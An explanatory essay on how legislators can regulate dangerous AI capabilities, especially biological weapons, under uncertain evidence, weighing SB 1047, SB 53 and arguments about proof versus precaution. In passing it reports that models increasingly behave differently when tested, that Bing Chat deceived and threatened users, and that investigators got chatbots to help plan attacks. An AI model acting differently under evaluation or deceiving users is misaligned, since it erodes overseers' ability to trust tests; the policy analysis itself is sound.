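# The evidence dilemma for legislators regulating dangerous AI capabilities

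## What legislators need to know before they regulate, and who knows it

Legislators in several countries are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) models that might help someone cause mass harm, before such harm has occurred. Biological weapons are the clearest case. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would make AI companies stop their chatbots from helping anyone build one. The members have no AI-assisted attack to study. Volz wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story from September 2026, that past examples of biological misuse had generally come from research settings rather than the real world. The members do have test results, most of them from the companies the bill would bind, and those companies' accounts of customers they found suspicious.

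One such account shows how hard this material is to interpret. In May 2026 a scientist asked Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, for help with a grant application to engineer mutations in the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, so that it would become more harmful as it repeatedly infected live animals. Such work can lead to vaccines but can also produce a worse virus. The case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a 154-page document with five biological cases, by the count in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic could tell that the work would take place at a military research institute, and it banned the accounts. But Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to make a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant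 secretary of defense who read the document before its release, had fewer doubts and spoke of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Legislators cannot tell which of them is right, because Anthropic did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls the legislator's position an "evidence dilemma". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the 96 experts who wrote the report. Governments requested it after a 2023 summit on AI safety, and it recommends no policies. Measures that a government takes early, on limited evidence, "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". But waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if AI abilities suddenly leap forward.

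Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keep both sides of the dilemma but state the risk of acting too early more strongly: it may entrench rules that are "ineffective or even harmful". The key findings of the 2025 edition attributed the dilemma to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress. The 2026 edition adds gaps in scientific understanding and "information asymmetries", meaning that developers know things about their models that nobody else does. A legislature can order a company to hand over results that already exist, though it can do little quickly about an immature science of testing.

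The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston observed that people cannot easily predict what a technology will do until it is widely used, and that by then it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are a very clear example, because the developer can change anything before release but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. AI differs from Collingridge's account in two ways. He worried that delay would make a technology hard to control, whereas here delay might lead to an epidemic. In his account, the information also comes from use, while some of what a legislator wants to know about a new model is in a company's files before release.

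One response is to sort risks by how severe they could be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe, but acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. It proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the abilities they depend on. This plan is for researchers, who can revise it within a month. Legislatures usually can't adjust that quickly because major statutes take years to draft and pass, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Meanwhile, the best models improve noticeably from month to month.

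### Models, tests and thresholds

The bills in question mostly concern *frontier models*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines these as the most capable foundation models. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that takes large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many different applications. Some laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which is measurable. But this is becoming a worse measure of capability, because developers now also improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer.

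A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, and its result is a capability finding. In biology, testers can seldom use the real task, because national security law and the Biological Weapons Convention restrict it and a published result might help an attacker. So researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue about how closely the substitute resembles the real task.

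Developers compare the findings with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability fixed in advance at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a "High" threshold for a model that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a "Critical" one for a model that could open up unprecedented pathways. A developer sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards in a *safety framework*. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and California's SB 53 has since made such documents a legal requirement. When a developer releases a model, it reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards in a *system card*.

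Most thresholds are described in words, and few frameworks put a number on the risk a company will accept, as regulators in aviation or nuclear power would expect. The developer, who wrote the threshold and will write the system card, therefore has to judge whether a given set of test scores amounts to "amplifying existing pathways". Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for reviewing, before release, a developer's decision that a model's risk is acceptable. In 2025 several companies applied their stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, which is a weaker claim than saying it had.

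### From capability to harm

A model can contribute to a biological attack only if it can do the dangerous task, a user gets more from it than from existing tools, someone with access intends harm, and the safeguards fail. These safeguards include the model's own refusals, the company's filters, and checks elsewhere, such as the screening of DNA orders.

If we treat each of these as a probability given the ones before it, the chance of harm is their product. Suppose a new test raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 100%. The estimated risk doubles, other things being equal. If very few people could turn the model's help into a working pathogen, the risk is still very small after doubling, and whether it is tolerable depends on how many people the pathogen would kill. Legislators will rarely have figures good enough for this calculation, but it is still useful for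 seeing what a piece of evidence leaves open.

| Kind of evidence | What it bears on | Who usually has it first |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Whether the model can do the task; with safeguards switched on, whether they hold | Developers, and testers to whom they give access |
| Human uplift studies | Whether people do better with the model than with existing tools | Developers and a few research groups |
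| Incident reports | Whether anyone is trying, and whether safeguards caught them | Developers |
| Observed harm | The whole chain, after the event | Victims and investigators |
| Forecasts | How soon any of this may change | Anyone, though developers can see unreleased models |

The most striking results come from tests of the model alone. OpenAI's o3, a now-old model from April 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. This is strong evidence of the model's ability but much weaker evidence of what a person at a bench could do with its advice. Scores can also be too high if the model saw the test questions in training, or too low if testers did not bring out its full ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in tests, which is another reason that a test that finds no dangerous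 ability does not show that the model lacks it.

*Human uplift studies* get closer to what a legislator wants to know. They give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, and compare how well each does the task. The difference estimates *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what search engines and other existing tools already make possible. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers centre their calculations on it. The early studies found small effects or none, mostly without statistical significance, but their samples were small and their participants were perhaps not the right people to test. A later study, which Anthropic published in 2025, deliberately tested models without the relevant safeguards and found that they gave substantial help on tasks that stood in for acquiring a bioweapon. By the end of that year the evidence was mixed but changing,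 and the newest result came from a developer. Some experts continue to think that the need for equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill would stop most novices, whatever a chatbot told them.

Incident reports can provide evidence of intent, but that evidence looks quite different in biology and computer security. The chikungunya case is ambiguous throughout, whereas Anthropic's chapter on cyberattacks describes victims. One operator, whose methods the company considers consistent with Russian state espionage, used AI agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. The same operator took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Because this harm has been observed, legislators don't need to speculate about whether anyone would do such a thing. It is harder to determine how much of the harm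 to attribute to AI. Anthropic calls the extra harm an attacker does with AI "uplift" and judges it by speed, scale and depth, but there is no comparison group of spies working without Claude.

Forecasts are the weakest kind of evidence, but often the only kind about models that do not exist yet. Bengio found experts split on risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks, with some expecting them to be decades away and others expecting society-wide harm within a few years. A developer's forecast about its own next model deserves more attention, because an outside forecaster could hardly be as specific. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4.

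### Why developers hold most of the evidence

A developer knows what data went into a model, what went wrong in training and how the model did on internal tests. It often has stronger models than the ones it sells. It can also see from its usage logs who is asking about what. Outsiders can't reproduce much of this, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Companies have respectable reasons for withholding some of this information. Rivals would learn from the training data, and attackers might learn from a detailed account of a biology test. Companies also have less respectable reasons. A company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to one that doesn't, and a bad finding, once public, is an argument for regulation. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason explains a given omission.

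Even generous disclosure can leave legislators not knowing how common AI misuse is. Anthropic says the cases it published are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. They also don't show how much misuse the company missed. Governments have some evidence of their own, particularly about foreign states, but much of it is secret.

Some checks need no cooperation from the companies. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reported in November that federal investigators posing as members of the public had gotten four leading chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT, to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid. This is good evidence that safeguards on widely used products fail, and it came from people with no stake in the result. But getting a chatbot's help with a plan doesn't establish that the plan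 would work, or that a search engine would have been much less useful. Investigators with ordinary accounts also can't examine a model before its release, when a rule could do the most good.

### What makes a rule proportionate

A *proportionate rule* imposes a burden that is justified by the size and likelihood of the harm and is no heavier than it needs to be. To write one, a lawmaker has to estimate how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The lawmaker also needs some idea of how much risk the rule would remove, since a rule can address a grave danger and barely reduce it. Finally, the lawmaker needs some idea of how much of a burden the rule would impose and whether something lighter would do nearly as well.

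Restricting AI models hinders legitimate research in biology, because weapon-makers and vaccine researchers often ask the same questions. Anthropic's tighter safeguards already restrict a wide range of such research queries. Weber would go further and limit the most capable tools to trusted researchers. Whether such a law would be proportionate depends heavily on which step between a model's capability and actual harm most determines the risk. If models give good advice but novices still fail because they lack materials, screening DNA orders might improve safety more than restricting the models would, and hinder science less. If the problem is that safeguards are easy to bypass, a duty to test them makes more sense. Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability does little on its own to support either choice.

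Evidence too weak to justify a ban on releasing a model may still justify a lighter rule. Requiring a large company to publish a safety framework or report incidents burdens it far less than a ban would. But a light rule that does nothing about a catastrophic risk is not proportionate either.

People who accept all of this still hold four different positions on what a legislature should do. Some want strict rules to wait for strong evidence of marginal risk, because a mistaken rule prevents useful research and may be hard to undo. Others answer that proof of a catastrophic harm may come only when the harm occurs, so legislators must act on tests, models and informed judgement. A third group would legislate now mainly to produce information, with stricter duties that take effect if a specified finding is made. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a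 statement of common ground among AI researchers, supports the information part of this position and calls for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers. A fourth group would share the most dangerous findings with government but withhold them from the public, because attackers could also use them.

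## The case for strong evidence before strict rules

In September 2024, the argument that strict rules should wait for strong evidence helped defeat SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks by state senator Scott Wiener. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a developer that spent $100 million on a model would have had to write, publish and follow safety protocols of its own choosing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would have needed a way to switch such models off, and firms that supplied computing power for training would have had duties too. A new state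 body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen development.

Governor Newsom objected in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation that went into them, when smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He thought a law about large models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He added that the bill ignored what people used a model for, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

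Newsom also complained about the evidence, and would not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" behind it. He did not define the phrase, but it most naturally means a study of what models can do now and how quickly that is changing, so that a law fits the models in use a year or two after it passes.

Newsom still agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. He thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

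Newsom's veto message makes a weaker case for requiring strong evidence first than its fame suggests. Its complaint that the bill focused on large models has little to do with how strong the evidence of catastrophic risk is, and if small models may be as dangerous, the obvious remedy is a wider law. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the veto with Newsom's insistence that developers must adopt safety protocols, since that was the bill's main requirement. Wiener, in a statement published by the California State Senate, said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had helped to craft the bill and rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. Newsom also never said what a trajectory analysis would have to show before he would sign.

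Newsom did ask for one, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he would work on it with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers and industry leaders. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted that Li had criticised the bill. Five days before the veto, she and 16 other researchers had published a more careful version of the argument.

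### A standard that rises with the commitment

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They don't define "highly committal", but they worry that significant legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. A fair reading is that the more burdensome a rule is and the harder it is to undo, the better the evidence for it should be. This is close to the idea that rules should be proportionate, and it allows light rules even when there is little evidence.

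The essay argued that current models might not have devastating consequences, but that "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" were likely to emerge in the near future. It called for an early warning system, with laboratory tests for dangerous abilities before release and reports of misuse afterwards, to give society time to act before a model crossed "predefined red lines". This position was between those of people who want strong regulation against extreme risks and people who want none for fear of slowing innovation.

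Their most useful proposal was a blueprint listing conditions that might arise, such as a specific model capability or a specific demonstrated harm, and matching each with candidate policy responses. People who disagree about whether AI will ever make large cyberattacks much more likely could still agree on what to do if it does. To build the blueprint, the authors proposed classifying the risks, studying the marginal risk of AI for each, classifying the possible interventions, and only then matching responses to conditions. The essay leaves all of these steps to future work.

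### Why a mistaken rule might be costly

Newsom's complaint about the wrong target has some technical support. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "no solid evidence" behind the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in President Biden's executive order on AI. In the following months, DeepSeek's R1 model strengthened their case by showing that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computation than before. A threshold that looked sensible in September 2024 could therefore soon miss models it was meant to cover.

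Legislators can revise a threshold, though. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, also defines a frontier model by its training computation, as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition. The wrong-target argument is therefore a better case for laws that are easy to revise than for having no laws.

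The argument about cost is stronger, at least against bans. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, classes AI with electricity and the internet. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, they oppose only what they see as overly aggressive safety laws, such as SB 1047. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), argues that a government measure is more "extraordinary", and so needs more justification, if it restricts activity because of harm that people anticipate but nobody has demonstrated, especially where a less restrictive alternative exists. A measure is also more extraordinary if it burdens companies whose tools might be misused instead of the people who misuse them, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers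 or executive orders. A statute that a legislature debates and passes does not bypass normal lawmaking, so on their account it should need somewhat less justification than an executive order with the same content.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is an attempt to keep dangerous AI abilities out of general circulation, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls were enormously expensive but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, because the core techniques are well known and openly downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep an ability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open models, then paid access to capable closed ones, and would probably end up licensing releases and controlling what researchers may publish. They think these restrictions would have to keep growing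 as capabilities advanced, and would gain only a few months.

They concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, so a few months could be worth having if defenders use them. Their argument is also much weaker against SB 1047 than against a licensing regime. The bill's shutdown duty, as the Los Angeles Times described it, covered models that developers directly control, which would not include copies on other people's computers. Some companies might still have hesitated to release open models for fear of liability, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

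A mistaken rule can sometimes be reversed, as US restrictions on encryption were. In the 1990s the government put export controls on encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this history as a warning about restricting a technology before anyone knows what it is good for. Their better example of permanence is the FBI's surveillance apparatus, which grew in response to terrorism with dynamite and remained in place.

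History can also support the other side on this point. Bommasani and colleagues, in the 2025 California report, describe how the internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community and left security for later. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained when the network became commercial, and by then it was too late to fix the underlying design. If early choices are hard to reverse, that is as much a reason to fix an insecure design early as to avoid a bad early rule. Which mistake is worse depends on the rule and the risk.

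### Marginal risk, with an example

The 2024 essay called for research in every field on the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing tools. Software security shows why that comparison matters. Programs called fuzzers feed a piece of software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what makes it fail. These and similar tools, which anyone can download free, have for years found flaws on a scale no human can match. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that language models improve on these tools, but the tools were already very effective.

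Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst working by hand finds two serious flaws a month, an analyst with a fuzzer finds 50, and one with a fuzzer and a language model finds 60. Comparing the last analyst with the first would show 58 extra flaws, but the model's marginal contribution is only ten. Defenders can use the same tools, often with better access to the systems under test, so the marginal risk could be even smaller. It could also be larger if the model can do things a fuzzer can't, such as turning a flaw into a working attack, which someone has to measure separately.

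Legislators can also be misled by their choice of baseline. If they compare each new model with whatever was available the month before, including the previous model, every step may look small while the total grows large. SB 53 avoids this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. The exclusion covers a chatbot that repeats a textbook, but not one that repeats what only other chatbots provide. Advice on why one person's experiment keeps failing is harder to classify, because no single website contains it, but a patient reader might piece it together from several.

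Some people draw a much stricter conclusion from marginal risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from the existing regulatory regime only once they understand AI's marginal risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, quotes the passage critically. Taken literally, Casado's position would hold even a mild new reporting duty to the standard that the 2024 essay reserves for highly committal policy. Both views are often called "evidence-based", so a legislator who hears the phrase should find out which one the speaker means.

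### What counts as evidence

Newsom received his analysis in June 2025. Five of the 2024 essay's authors worked on the California report. Li was one of its three leaders, Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer, and Daniel Ho, Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisers. The report's view of evidence is broader than the phrase "high evidentiary standard" might suggest.

In medicine, good evidence often means a randomised trial, but the science of testing AI is too immature for policymakers to insist on anything like that. Bommasani and colleagues therefore accept other kinds of systematic analysis, including computer models and simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with how earlier technologies and industries developed. Observed harm also counts as evidence, but it isn't the only kind that matters. They give the example of a nuclear weapon, which people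 can reliably predict would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode.

This example shows that a prediction can be good enough to act on, but not that predictions about AI are. Physicists can predict what a bomb will do because they have a well-tested theory of what happens inside it. Nobody has a comparable theory for using a model's score on a virology test to predict how many people will die. The report's history of climate research is perhaps a better guide. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute treated a 25% rise in carbon dioxide concentrations by 2000 as realistic, and researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled the course of global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%. These projections were useful long before the worst of the harm. They also rested on physical measurements, and scientists could check them over time. Forecasts of AI misuse have had little time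 to build such a record.

Still, the wider definition affected the report's conclusions. The report judged that evidence of risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of loss of control over AI, had grown even between the draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. Much of this evidence came from companies' own findings about their models' capabilities. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks, and that a revision within months might reach the critical level. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The report treats these findings as a reason for concern, although none of them was a case of actual harm. It does not say whether they met a high evidentiary standard, and it takes no side on any particular bill.

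A month later 20 scholars, again including Li and Bommasani, published a successor to the 2024 essay in the journal *Science*. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said that fields differ in what evidence they accept. Health policy may rely on randomised trials, he said, while economic policy may rely on forecasts. He acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance". The *Science* article is mainly concerned with how policy can speed up the production of evidence, for instance through disclosure and outside testing, so that a lack of good evidence doesn't paralyse lawmakers. The emphasis has shifted considerably since September 2024, and it now overlaps heavily with the case for laws that gather evidence first.

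### The position in late 2026

By November 2026 some of the same people had shifted the argument again. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation called STABL and explain its outlook with a two-by-two chart. One axis is how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously that person takes the bottlenecks that slow this transformation, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. They place themselves high on both. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects are felt.

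They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every bottleneck, and note that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share this expectation and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology. They also disagree with people who want to protect existing institutions from change. Delay "can buy valuable time", they say, but shouldn't become a goal in itself. To manage risk, they want a broad range of defences, and they say the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Building resilience could mean funding security testing at hospitals and power grids, or improving the screening of DNA orders. Such measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

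This changes what a capability finding can do to the argument. In 2024 the complaint was that nobody understood the risks well enough. In 2026 these three authors accept rapid progress and expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a new test result that shows a dangerous ability would hardly surprise them. They would want to know whether restricting the model would keep that ability from attackers for long, and whether the same effort would do more good at the hospital or the DNA supplier. A dangerous capability evaluation will rarely settle either question. (They are also only three people, and the essay's other authors may not agree with them.)

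### What finding short of harm would be enough?

In autumn 2024, an article in the newsletter Transformer challenged everyone calling for evidence-based AI policy to name the concrete findings that would persuade them to act, because ideally there will never be an AI catastrophe to serve as evidence. The article suggested that those who refuse may really want to prevent regulation altogether.

The suspicion seems unfair to the 2024 essay, which proposed a blueprint of just this kind and listed "specific model capabilities" among the conditions that might call for a response. So a capability finding could in principle be enough, but neither the essay nor Newsom specified one that would be. In the 2025 interview, Bommasani still said policymakers need to think about how evidence can best inform action. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who favours extraordinary measures to specify where those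 measures would stop, because otherwise the demands will escalate. One could fairly ask them how much justification they would accept as enough.

The case for waiting for strong evidence suggests what finding would justify a strict rule on biological weapons, although none of its proponents has endorsed this standard. A human uplift study would show that the publicly released model, with its safeguards on, greatly helps people without special training. The help would be with a step that DNA screening and controls on materials don't already block. If a study found this, and the proposed rule covered only models with that ability, it is hard to see what objection would remain except that open models might soon catch up.

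Narayanan has proposed a trigger for regulating a different danger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In a September 2026 Substack post, he argued that more capable AI need not mean less human control as long as people remain involved at enough points in the process. A fully closed loop could change that, and he called it "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing thresholds or harm thresholds. A regulator that found such a loop could act before anyone was hurt.

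Narayanan did not say how a regulator would recognise a closed loop, or how nearly closed it would have to be. He, Kapoor and Bommasani plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Outside tests like these can show what a released model can do, but Narayanan's trigger depends on how much of a company's own research still involves people, which the tests can't show.

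## The case against waiting for proof

A legislature that waits for strong evidence depends on someone producing it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that in AI this may not happen, and that waiting can itself be the reason. They wrote in February 2025, five months after Newsom's veto, partly in response to the 2024 essay that wanted a high evidentiary standard for "highly committal" policy. They object to treating today's evidence as a fair sample of what there is to know, not to evidence itself.

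### Why today's evidence is a poor sample

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot for browsing the web, which was sometimes deceptive or aggressive and even threatened users. Microsoft patched the problems, but Casper and colleagues point out that it never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind them, although one would have helped other researchers considerably. Bing Chat couldn't directly harm anyone, but a more capable system might fail in a similar way, and outsiders would have learned little from the first failure.

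Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group of people, but the model will still show subtler prejudice in the words and ideas it associates with that group. Policymakers who act only on measured harms will tend to miss the subtler prejudice. Casper and colleagues give this as one reason dangers go unnoticed. With biological weapons, uneven measurement could also exaggerate the danger, because asking a model virology questions costs much less than watching novices work in a laboratory. Legislators therefore see a lot of the evidence that is least useful for judging what an attacker could do.

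An unprecedented disaster has no earlier cases to study. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. But nine successes prove very little, because even if every launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would have succeeded about 39% of the time. For the same reason, a few years without an AI-assisted biological attack are weak evidence of safety.

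Finally, the evidence depends on who does the research. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers, which found that the papers overwhelmingly emphasised how well systems perform. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), a magazine article that restates much of the case, reports that only 2% of them mentioned any negative potential. It also cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them.

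Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about the 2024 essay itself. They found that five of its 17 authors had business affiliations that the essay didn't disclose, among them a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. The 17 later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Readers deserved to know this. It is a reason to check the essay's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Casper and colleagues also thank two of the essay's authors, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions.

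### How a high bar can keep the evidence away

A legislature that says it will regulate once it has strong evidence of danger would need to get much of that evidence from the companies. A company knows that a clear written finding could lead to regulation and might also lose it a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues quote ordinary legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw could end up in front of a jury. So a cautious company may investigate less or write less down, leaving the legislature without the evidence it is waiting for.

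To break this circle, Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, and they list 15 regulatory goals of this kind, from registering models to protecting whistleblowers.

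This puts them closer to the 2024 essay than their tone suggests, since both would require stronger evidence for a ban than for a reporting duty. They disagree more about whether anyone could tell when the evidence was strong enough. Casper and colleagues call the essay's proposed milestones "unworkably vague". One milestone was a classification of AI risks, and they note that a large database of such risks already existed when the essay appeared. Opponents of regulation can always ask for another study if nobody can say what would satisfy the standard.

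Companies don't always follow the incentive behind this circle. In early 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI and Google both published warnings about their own models' abilities. But a company that discloses voluntarily can stop when disclosure would harm its business, which is most likely when the finding is serious.

### What tobacco and oil companies knew

Casper and colleagues think calls to wait for proof resemble a tactic that industries have used before. In what they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook", an industry facing regulation funds efforts to cast doubt on the science, then argues that the science is too uncertain to act on. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues covers two of the same historical cases in more detail.

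Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. That year tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while their privately funded research was confirming the danger. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in January 1964. A cancer doctor nevertheless told Congress in 1965 that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for that kind of warning and fought a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones.

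Later documents made the strategy plain. "Doubt is our product", a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document showed that companies knew their voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing didn't work, and promoted them partly to head off mandatory rules. In a 1998 settlement with state attorneys general, the companies agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. In 2006 a federal court found that they had violated racketeering law (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*).

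The number of deaths caused by the delay is harder to establish. Theodore Holford of Yale estimated that smoking had killed 17.7 million Americans since 1964, and that tobacco control had prevented another 8 million deaths, according to WGBH's *50 years after landmark warning 8 million fewer smoking deaths* (2014). Neither figure measures deaths caused by the delay, because many people would have smoked under any law. The University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general’s tobacco warning 50 years ago*, an account of the same study, reports that controls averted 11% of the expected premature deaths in the first decade and 48% between 2004 and 2012. Because such measures take decades to reach full effect, an earlier start would probably have saved a great many people.

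The oil industry's early forecasts of global warming were quite good, and its 1968 study mentioned melting ice caps and rising seas. In a 1980 booklet, the American Petroleum Institute looked forward to more fossil fuel use and played down the climate risks. Six months earlier, the Stanford engineer John Laurmann had told the Institute's own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Ten years later, the physicist Fred Singer was still writing that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

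*Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* (Sanderson and O’Neill, 2020) uses a simple model of the world economy and climate to estimate how the cost of limiting warming depends on the year in which countries begin to cut emissions. Starting in 2020 instead of 1980 raised the total discounted cost of staying below 2°C by only about 20%, partly because countries that put off the cuts also put off paying for them. For a limit of 1.5°C, the cost doubled, and by 2020 each further year of delay added about $5 trillion, because that limit was by then almost out of reach. Waiting can be fairly cheap for a long time and then become extremely expensive, and it is hard to know in advance when that will happen.

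### Where the comparison breaks down

Casper and colleagues print the remarks from 1965 and 1990 beside a passage from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages are strikingly similar, but that doesn't show Lofgren was wrong, since people may ask for more evidence either to stall or because there isn't enough.

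In 1965 there was enough evidence about smoking to act on, because researchers could compare large numbers of smokers with non-smokers, and the companies' own work agreed with the published studies. Nobody has shown that an AI developer is withholding comparable proof that its model will enable a biological attack, and it may be that nobody has such proof. The two histories are therefore a good argument for making companies disclose what they know, but a much weaker one for a strict rule when everyone has little evidence.

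Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the alarming prediction turned out to be right. The restrictions on encryption in the 1990s would be an example of the opposite. A fair test would measure how often early warnings came true across many cases, but neither their paper nor the California report attempts one.

The California report says it does not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives or incentives as tobacco and oil companies, or that AI will develop along the same path. Many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, though only time will show whether they are held accountable for their promises. Some commenters on the draft thought this record already made the comparison unfair. Hiscott concedes that some AI leaders publicise the dangers of their own products, which tobacco executives hardly did. He suggests, cynically, that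 executives who stress how dangerous and difficult AI is may persuade regulators that only the industry can manage it. If so, a company could have reasons to exaggerate a finding as well as to hide one.

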